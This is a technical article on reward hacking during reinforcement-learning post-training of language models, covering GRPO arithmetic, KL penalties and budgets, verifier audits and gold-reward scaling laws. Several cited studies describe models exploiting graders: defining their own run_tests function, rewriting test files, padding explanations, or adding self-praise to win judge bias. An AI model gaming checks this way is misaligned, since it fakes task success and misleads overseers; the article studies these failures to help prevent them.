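# Early Stopping, KL Budgets and Held-Out Metrics as Guards Against Reward Hacking After Performance Saturates

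## What happens when reward keeps rising after performance has levelled off

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so it may keep rising after the model has stopped getting better at the task, or has begun to get worse. Developers can guard against this by penalizing or limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, capping the reward, checking the model with graders that aren't used in training, returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, or setting rules for when to end the run. How well each guard works depends on what drives the score up once real improvement has ended.

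The *policy* is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The *verifier* grades the policy's responses. It may be a program that runs tests or compares final answers, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), or a second language model that checks the response against a written rubric. Training maximises the verifier's score, called the *proxy reward*. *True performance* is how well the policy does what its designers want, which they can usually only estimate.

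Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field guide to runs on small hardware budgets, divides one training step into six stages. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. The policy writes a group of complete responses to each prompt, say eight or sixteen, and the software records the probability of every token. The verifier scores each response. The trainer converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how well each response did compared with the others in its group. It then compares the policy's current probability for each token with the recorded one, multiplies that ratio by the advantage, and clips the ratio to a narrow band so that no single batch can move the policy far. Finally, it adjusts the policy's weights. The adjusted policy writes the next batch, so a trick that earns reward in one batch appears more often in the next, where it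 can earn reward again.

True performance is not part of this loop. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Defining reward hacking

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes a typical pattern in which training reward keeps rising while quality on downstream tests peaks and then declines. Training past that peak is *overoptimization*. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws while true performance stays flat or falls.

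Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although its owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Unhackable proxies are rare because, over the set of all stochastic policies, which includes language models, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy as the true reward does. This result covers all possible policies, so it doesn't establish whether a particular training run will end in reward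 hacking.

For a run in progress a more useful definition comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They write the score J that a judge model gives a response as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the response's true quality, B is the joint effect of the judge's biases (a liking for length, flattery, self-praise or particular words) and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs while the average of B rises and the average of r_true does not. The distinction between B and ε matters because noise has no direction, so no habit of the policy can reliably raise it. A bias attaches to some feature of the text, and the policy can learn to produce more of that feature.

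Under this definition, a policy's drift toward self-praise counts as hacking only once its answers stop improving. Stopping training at that point requires knowing when r_true stops rising, but nobody can observe r_true in an ordinary run.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. One judge scored responses against the rubric, a second detected a chosen feature such as self-praise, and the training reward was the rubric score plus 0.5 whenever the feature was present. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, in eight such settings. In six of them, the training reward climbed while the rubric score levelled off or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, the model ended at 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. No hacking appeared in the other two settings, probably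 because the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to amplify it. Whether a policy exploits a judge's bias therefore depends on whether it already produces the favoured feature occasionally. The rubric score in these runs also came from a language model, so it is a cleaner reference than the biased score but can still be wrong.

### Saturation, stalled runs and overfitting

*Saturation* is the stage of a training run after true performance has stopped rising. The training log does not record it directly, and two other conditions look similar in the log.

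In a stalled run, the model stops learning before it has learned the task. Reward in Verma's first serious attempt stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was so hard that no response ever passed, which left no success to reinforce. A less extreme stall is harder to recognise because its curve can flatten like that of a finished run. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), accuracy on 283 fixed validation targets rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 steps and reached only 25.4% by step 300, when about three answers in four were still wrong. Reward differences within groups were scarce throughout. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a worse stall, in which 85% of groups supplied no gradient at the lowest point because nearly every response in them failed.

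A run can also look stalled while the model is still learning. Verma nearly stopped a 32-billion-parameter run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily on the remaining steps. The average reward cannot separate these cases, so he recommends logging the share of all-right groups and the share of all-wrong groups separately.

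Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization by what differs between the rising score and the falling one. In overfitting, the data differ, so the model does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the model gets better at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Testing on new prompts with the old verifier will therefore expose overfitting, but it can miss hacking entirely, because the tricks that raise the verifier's score usually work on new prompts too.

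*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports a clear case of overfitting in agents that learn to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. When the agents were rewarded only for success, the selected checkpoint succeeded in 88.0% of runs on held-out scenarios. The model at step 1,000 succeeded in 83.0%, although success on the training scenarios stayed high. Adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered held-out success at step 1,000 by another eight points. Agents with the bonus often tried familiar attacks before they had seen any evidence that those attacks would work, which helped on the training machines but transferred poorly. A badly chosen incentive can therefore make overfitting worse, so a real run may not fit into a single category.

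### Where the pressure goes late in a run

Many current runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, and its arithmetic shows which prompts still move the policy late in training. The *group-relative advantage* of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a program grades eight responses to one prompt, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven update.

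Suppose the prompt is a programming task that the model cannot solve. Seven honest attempts fail, and one response passes because it detects the tests and prints the expected output. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, these values are +2.47 and −0.35.) The advantages would be the same if the passing response were a real solution.

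Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards, the update from a group of G responses with k passes points from the failed responses toward the passing ones and is scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. For groups of eight, this multiplier is 0.33 at one pass, 0.43 at two, 0.50 at four, and 0 at eight. The push toward the exploit therefore grows as the exploit spreads from one response in eight to four, then shrinks, and disappears once all eight responses cheat. The log then shows full marks and no gradient for that prompt, exactly as it would if the model had mastered the prompt.

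Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups more weight. A group with a single pass produces 66% of the largest possible update with the division and 44% without it, as in the variant called Dr. GRPO. When scores are graded rather than pass/fail, the division also magnifies very small differences between them.

Groups in which every response earns the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that they would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. *EP-GRPO* (2026) measured a run on mathematics problems and found no variation in reward in 58.77% of 16,882 steps, with the share rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. As the model improves, easy prompts stop contributing, and the reward-driven part of the update comes from the remaining prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned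 LLMs* (2026) offers this as the explanation for a run that showed no learning. The run visited each of its 30 prompts about 80 times, so a prompt with eight equally good refusals soon stopped contributing and a handful of others dominated. The run learned after the set grew to 1,000 prompts, though the paper did not measure how many groups had no variation in reward.

Late in training, the updates therefore come mainly from prompts where responses still earn different rewards. Some are hard problems that the policy is learning to solve. On others, only an exploit passes, or the verifier gives different scores to responses of equal quality. The update doesn't distinguish between these cases. None of these studies measured how many of the remaining prompts are exploitable, so the arithmetic shows how reward hacking could emerge late in a run, but not that it usually does.

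A prompt whose sampled answers all pass can still provide a training signal later. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call such prompts "reward-saturated", a term that describes one prompt's scores, not the run's true performance. They trained two small Qwen3 models only on problems where eight sampled answers had all been right. Ordinary GRPO still raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for the smaller model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for the larger. This is probably because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will still produce at least one wrong answer in a group of eight about one time in three. When the researchers had the policy write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group, the averages rose to 31.53 and 41.22. Even in a step where the answers within each group all receive the same reward, a penalty on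 distance from the starting model, if the run has one, still changes the weights.

### An experiment with an exact true reward

The harm a flawed verifier does is hard to measure because the true reward of a single response usually can't be computed. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute it. The task uses access-control gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the sensitivity of the data. This makes 124,416 possible requests, few enough to check them all. The model sees a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. The program lists every minimal set of features that is enough to settle the decision, so it can determine which of the model's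 stated reasons mattered. The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how much of a minimal set the explanation covers), minus penalties for excess length and for naming the wrong decision.

The team then degraded this verifier in seven ways. An "outcome-only" version checks the decision word but not the reasons. A "sufficiency" version checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. Of the other five, one measures only recall, one misreads citations at random, one groups similar features together, one works from rules with one rule missing, and one uses a language model to read the citations.

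Such a verifier can be audited without training anything. The researchers wrote probe explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some probes were faithful, some were half-complete, and others cited everything, gave only the decision, gave the wrong decision, or cited only distractors. The researchers scored each probe with both the degraded and the exact verifier. *Selection error* is the probability that the degraded verifier prefers the worse of two probes, with a tie counting as one half. The *signed gap* is the average amount by which the degraded verifier scores too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). On the first pass, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier had one of 0.208.

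They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact program also scored every response. All runs started at a true reward of 0.731 on gates not used in training. The audit columns below come from a second pass on gates drawn from the training distribution.

| Verifier in training | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
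| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.838 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68 | 0.667 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678 |
| Random misreading, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16 | 0.875 |
| Similar features lumped | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9 | 0.844 |
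| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The outcome-only run is an extreme example of the case in which all eight responses pass. Nearly every response contained the right decision word, so the proxy reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of 150 steps had no training signal. True reward drifted slightly down, although the run with the exact verifier showed that there was still a good deal to learn.

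Under the sufficiency verifier, the proxy finished at 0.940 on held-out gates while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its responses with irrelevant features. One late response cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 from the proxy but 0.55 from the exact program. The responses did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding. The gap between the two scores opened in the first steps, before true performance had levelled off.

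At the two higher rates, random misreading did about as much harm as padding, although Arunkumar and colleagues classify it as dilution, a milder category. The noisy verifiers' scores ended near 0.5, low enough to worry anyone monitoring them, whereas the padded run's scores were near perfect. The verifier with a missing rule also gave scores that were far too low, but it did no damage. Group-relative advantages subtract the group's mean, so an error that shifts every score by the same amount cancels out, and only ranking errors affect the policy.

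The audit distinguishes these outcomes fairly well. Runs were harmless when selection error was low. When it was high, they showed hacking if the verifier was optimistic and dilution if it was pessimistic. Predicting starvation also requires a short pilot run to count how many groups have unequal scores. The language-model judge was a fair test of the audit because the researchers informally expected the policy to hack the judge, while the audit results suggested otherwise. The run ended level with the exact verifier's, though this was only one run with one judge. An audit of this kind also needs probes with a known true ranking, which a program supplied here but people would have to supply for essays or medical advice.

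The team repeated the work in a second software framework, with different settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and saw the same kinds of failure. Sufficiency training lowered true reward in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The losses were smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the difference but did not find the cause. The starved outcome-only run also did more harm on one repeat than it had originally, losing 0.094, as much as the padded run, while its proxy stayed near the maximum.

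No model in the study had more than about four billion parameters, and an attempt with eight billion ran out of memory. Phi-3.5-mini showed no clear damage from the sufficiency verifier at first, but after longer training on worked examples had made it better at the task, the same verifier lowered its score by 0.087. A stronger model, whether larger or better trained, may therefore be able to exploit a verifier that a weaker one does not.

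## The KL penalty: how it holds a policy near its starting point

A KL penalty subtracts reward when the policy moves away from a *reference policy*, a fixed earlier copy of the model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. The reference policy rarely writes the strange responses that fool a verifier, so a policy that stays close to it should rarely write them either. Developers often suspect that a verifier has flaws without knowing where they are, and the penalty helps them guard against those flaws without changing the verifier. But it also discourages anything else the reference policy rarely does, including skills that the developers want.

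### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the *KL divergence* of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that drops half of what the reference policy would write, and keeps the rest in proportion, is log 2 or about 0.69 nats away. A policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times is log 1000 or about 6.9 nats away.

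Training with a penalty maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets how much reward each nat costs.

This objective has an exact solution. Take the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the proxy reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

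β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

The odds between any two responses are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Two responses with the same reward keep their original odds. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

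### A rare exploit and an equally rare skill

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a thousand responses, and the exploit earns a reward 1 higher than any other response. At β = 0.1 the exploit's weight is 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22.0, against 0.999 for everything else. The optimal policy therefore uses it 22.0/23.0 of the time, or about 96%. At β = 0.2 the weight is 0.001 × exp(5), or about 0.148, and the share falls to 13%.

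| β | How often the optimal policy uses the exploit | Distance from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.43 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 2.36 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

Most of the change happens within a factor of two in β. To choose a safe value in advance, developers would need to know roughly how much reward the exploit yields and how rare it is, and if they knew that much, they would probably fix the verifier instead.

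Every number in the table would be the same if the response were a correct method of proof instead of an exploit, as long as the model initially found it once in a thousand attempts and it earned the same extra reward. A β of 0.2 would therefore hold the proof method to 13% too.

The penalty favours honest behaviour when good responses are common under the reference policy and exploits are very rare. If each competed only with unrewarded responses at β = 0.1, a skill that starts at 5% would end above 99.9%, while an exploit that starts at one in a million would end at about 2%. That situation describes early preference training fairly well, because the aim was to make a model choose its better answers more often. It fits less well when developers want a model to learn long chains of reasoning that it seldom produced before training.

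Verifier noise makes the tradeoff worse. If a pass-or-fail verifier wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. At β = 0.1, the rare skill in the example then ends at 29% instead of 96%, even though the policy cannot exploit the noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the same pattern. Without regularization, random errors mostly slow learning, but under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget, they also lower the final accuracy.

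The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, randomly flipping the reward lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points under a KL penalty. Those runs also used a fixed number of epochs and did not clip the probability ratio. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so some of the loss came from other parts of the set-up.

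### Estimating the penalty and applying it

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so trainers estimate the KL divergence from responses sampled from the current policy. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Averaged over many responses, this sum is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the KL divergence. For a single response, it can be negative.

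John Schulman proposed a steadier estimator in a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. If ρ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the current policy's, the estimate is

ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats. The plain log ratio is +0.693 when the policy samples the first token and −0.405 when it samples the second. Schulman's estimator gives 0.193 and 0.095. Both estimators average 0.144, but Schulman's varies far less and never goes below zero.

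The trainer can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In preference training it usually goes into the reward. For example, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) subtract β times the log ratio from the reward model's score. In *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues (2024) instead add Schulman's estimator to the loss as a separate term.

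Whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss matters late in a run, when the responses within many groups earn equal task rewards. If the penalty is part of the reward and every response in a group passes, the responses' rewards differ only by the penalty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, so even a small coefficient produces a full-sized update toward the responses most like the reference policy's. With the penalty in the loss, the same group produces only an update proportional to β.

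A less obvious problem with putting the estimator in the loss is that a good estimate of a quantity can have the wrong gradient. On freshly sampled tokens, the gradient of the plain log ratio averages to zero, so it would not restrain the policy. The gradient of Schulman's estimator averages to the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which weights the sum by the reference policy's probabilities.

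The two directions of the KL divergence differ most for rare behaviour. Suppose an exploit depends on one token that the reference policy picks once in a thousand times, and the policy now picks it half the time. The divergence is 2.76 nats in the usual direction and 0.69 in reverse. A trainer that differentiates Schulman's estimator therefore restrains a new exploit much less than the formula for π* suggests, unless the code corrects for this. As a result, the strength of the constraint may differ between two runs with the same reported β.

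Early work on preference training often let β vary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose a target divergence and used a controller to steer toward it. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has moved too far, β rises, and if it is closer than the target, β falls. The largest change is 2% per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. A policy that finds an exploit and adopts it within a few dozen steps can outrun such a controller.

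A controller also lowers the penalty on a policy that stays near its starting point, until the policy reaches the target distance or can gain no more reward. Once real improvement has ended, the lower penalty may lead the policy to move the remaining distance by exploiting flaws in the grader.

### Tests against a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether a KL penalty produces a better final policy or only a less trained one. Human judgement was too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its score the *gold reward*. They used this model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.

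In the penalty experiment, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, and only the penalty coefficient varied. The runs lay on the same curve when gold reward was plotted against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, at a smaller KL divergence, but it did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty's effect on gold reward was similar to that of early stopping.

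In this experiment, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. The closed form suggests a reason, since π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies at its distance from the reference. A penalty therefore pushes the policy toward more proxy reward per nat. Developers who watch only the proxy score would think the penalty had helped. Because of the wider gap, the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

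Gao and colleagues also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO already discourages large moves away from a *recent* version of the policy, which also slows its drift from the initial policy. They did not know why this indirect constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Their finding is strong evidence against assuming that a KL penalty filters out bad reward, but it comes from one algorithm and one family of reward models.

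Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty was useful when the reward was harder to exploit. They repeated the gold-reward design with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 44 million and a gold model of seven billion. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they flipped 25% of the preference labels. With a single proxy and noisy labels, eliminating overoptimization required a β of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

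They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. One rule took the lowest score. Another subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean, which lowers the score of any response on which the proxies disagree. Without a KL penalty, both rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a penalty of β = 0.01, a twentieth of what the single proxy needed, both prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

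The rare-exploit example shows why the combination can succeed. Suppose taking the lowest score cuts the exploit's extra reward from 1 to 0.2 but leaves an honest skill's at 1, because the exploit fails on at least one of the five proxies. At β = 0.1, the exploit's share falls from 96% to 0.7%, while an equally rare skill still reaches 96%. Raising β alone could not separate the two.

The approach depends on the proxy reward models making different mistakes. The five in Coste and colleagues' study shared a pretrained model and a training set, so a flaw common to all five would get past either rule for combining their scores, and the small KL penalty would offer little protection. Coste and colleagues also measured success with a gold model, which may miss some flaws itself.

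### Why reasoning runs often drop the penalty

The case for a KL penalty looks weaker in reasoning training, where a program usually checks the final answer, than it did for learned reward models. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert notes that reasoning runs still use regularization but follow different best practices from preference training.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe by Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL term. Yu and colleagues reason that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its initial distribution, so penalizing that movement works against the purpose of the run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, add that a learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, a limit that a rule-based checker doesn't have. Without the penalty, the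 trainer also doesn't have to hold a reference model in memory or run it on every response.

The second argument is sound for a checker that measures the task, but it fails for one with a loophole, because that checker scores exploits incorrectly however far the policy is from its starting point.

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, keeps a KL penalty for much longer runs. It argues that removing the penalty makes more sense when training starts from a raw pretrained model than from a model that can already write coherent chains of thought, as Nvidia's could. But as the run went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. To fix this, the team reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the trained policy, and also reset the optimizer's internal state, when validation results stalled or got worse.

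Resetting the reference to the current policy loosens the constraint. If a run reaches its optimum with coefficient β and the trainer makes that policy the new reference, the closed form gives the next optimum as the *original* reference reweighted by exp(2r/β). One reset allows as much movement as halving β from the start, and a second allows as much as dividing it by three. In the earlier example, β = 0.2 holds the exploit to 13%, but after one reset the same coefficient allows 96%.

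Real runs seldom reach the optimum before a reset, so these figures are upper limits on the reward's effect, but the direction of the effect still holds. A reset lets the policy develop exploits as freely as skills, and the penalty then holds it near behaviour that includes any exploit it has already learned. Checking a checkpoint for exploits therefore matters more just before it becomes the reference than at almost any other time in the run. A reset also returns the logged divergence to zero, so developers who want to track the total divergence need to keep the first reference and measure from it too.

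### Penalties in tasks with a known loophole

Coding tasks with a deliberate loophole are well suited to testing the penalty because researchers can count the exploits exactly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution. If the model defines its own run_tests in its response, that function replaces the real tests, and a wrong solution can earn full marks.

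Training included a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The model could initially solve about 20% of the standard problems, and exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs on them without a monitor. On an easier set, where the model could initially solve 49%, this happened in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made only minor differences.

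These results show that a KL penalty can have almost no effect. Passing the tests added 3.0 points to the reward. For an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for full adoption is 0.001 × 6.9, or about 0.007 points. Even for one that starts at one in a billion, it is only 0.02. If the penalty is applied in the loss, the comparison changes slightly, because dividing by the group's standard deviation puts passing and failing responses about 2 or more apart whatever the raw reward, but the penalty is still far too small to matter at the optimum. Wong and colleagues tuned their settings for performance and then kept them fixed across environments, so we can't tell from their runs how a β a hundred times larger would have affected hacking or learning.

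The closed form fits the effect of easier problems better than it fits the hacking itself. An exploit has an advantage only where honest attempts fail. On a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time and exploits 0.1% of the time, both kinds of response earn the same reward, so π* keeps honest solutions 200 times as common as exploits at any positive β. The trained policies were nowhere near that ratio, probably because the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them, so exploits rewarded on unsolvable problems spread to solvable ones.

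In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns both its solution file and the test file, so it can change the target or rewrite the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the task in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and report that its original settings have no KL term.

Even without a penalty, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. One of them, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, was cheating in about 60% of its responses by the end. The researchers also trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained cheating. After both stages, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not cheated before did so in 96% of its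 responses. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the run, cheating stayed near zero.

That result shows a weakness in any KL penalty whose reference policy already uses an exploit. If the reference policy uses it 1.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, then at β = 0.2 and an extra reward of 1, the optimal policy uses it 64% of the time instead of 13%. These figures are only an illustration, because the models' actual starting rates were close to zero. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. At 5%, a three-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 19% hacking, and at 10% and 20% it reached roughly 45% to 52%. Cleaning the reference policy's training data may therefore reduce hacking more than raising β would.

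Changing the verifier can also reduce hacking when nothing holds the policy near its reference. Li and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty, starting from a checkpoint that already cheated in about a quarter of its Countdown-Code responses. A stricter checker examined 28% of the responses that passed the ordinary test, starting with groups in which few had passed, and gave a negative reward to any exploit it caught. Hacking fell to near zero within 40 steps. In one comparison run that did the same amount of checking on randomly chosen groups, about half of the responses were still exploits at the end, so the result depended heavily on which groups were checked.

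Helff and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model is supposed to state a general rule, but a weak checker tests only whether its output gives the right label for each example, so a list of the labels also passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, proxy and true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. A second checker also tested the answer on a logically identical version of the puzzle, where a memorised list fails. Training with that checker eliminated the shortcut.

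These hack rates don't show the effect of β, because the models, loopholes and rewards differ along with the penalty. A proper test would repeat one of these tasks at several values of β, from 0.001 up to the range where the closed form predicts an effect, and report both the hack rate and the honest solve rate.

A newer proposal, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, applies the penalty to the prompt tokens instead of the response tokens. At each prompt token, the trained model and the reference model each predict the next token, and the loss grows as their predictions diverge. Since the policy doesn't write the prompt, keeping these predictions unchanged doesn't directly reduce its reward. The aim is to preserve how the network represents the task while still letting it find new answers.

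Across three tasks, this kept hack rates under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, with equal or better accuracy on the real task. The paper's explanation is that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the prompt, and it reports that adjusting internal activations on the prompt worked better than adjusting them on the response. The closed form for π* can't explain the lower hack rates because it covers only the probabilities of responses. If the result holds for larger models and for exploits that don't depend on reinterpreting the task, what is held fixed may matter more than the size of β.

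## Setting a KL budget, and what the distance cannot see

A KL budget limits how far a policy may move from the reference policy during a run. Unlike a penalty, it has no effect until the policy reaches the limit. The limit is best set at the divergence where true performance peaks, which experiments with a gold reward can locate. But that divergence depends on the optimizer, the reward model and the amount of preference data. Harmless changes of style also use up the budget, just as exploits do.

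### How gold reward rises and falls with distance

Gao and colleagues measured the peak with the same six-billion-parameter gold model they used to test the KL penalty. The proxies had three million to three billion parameters and, in the main experiments, trained on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. The labels contained no random errors, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled the better one.

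The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. This leaves the model's weights alone but changes the distribution of its answers. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

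Under both methods gold reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws later reduce it. Both are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

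Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict gold reward up to n = 60,000. They also checked how well the reinforcement learning law extrapolated, but not on data collected after they had chosen its form. The reinforcement learning law probably fails near the start of a run, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold reward comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would still raise gold reward, only more slowly than the proxy.

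### From a fitted curve to a budget

The peak of the reinforcement learning law follows from setting its derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

so that

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The KL budget is d*², or exp(2α/β − 2) nats, and the gold reward at the peak is βd*. For best-of-n, the same step gives d* = α/(2β).

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning budget very sensitive to the fitted constants. For example, with invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the peak lies at d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. Increasing β by 20%, to 0.18, moves the peak to d = 5.9, or about 35 nats, which cuts the budget to about a third.

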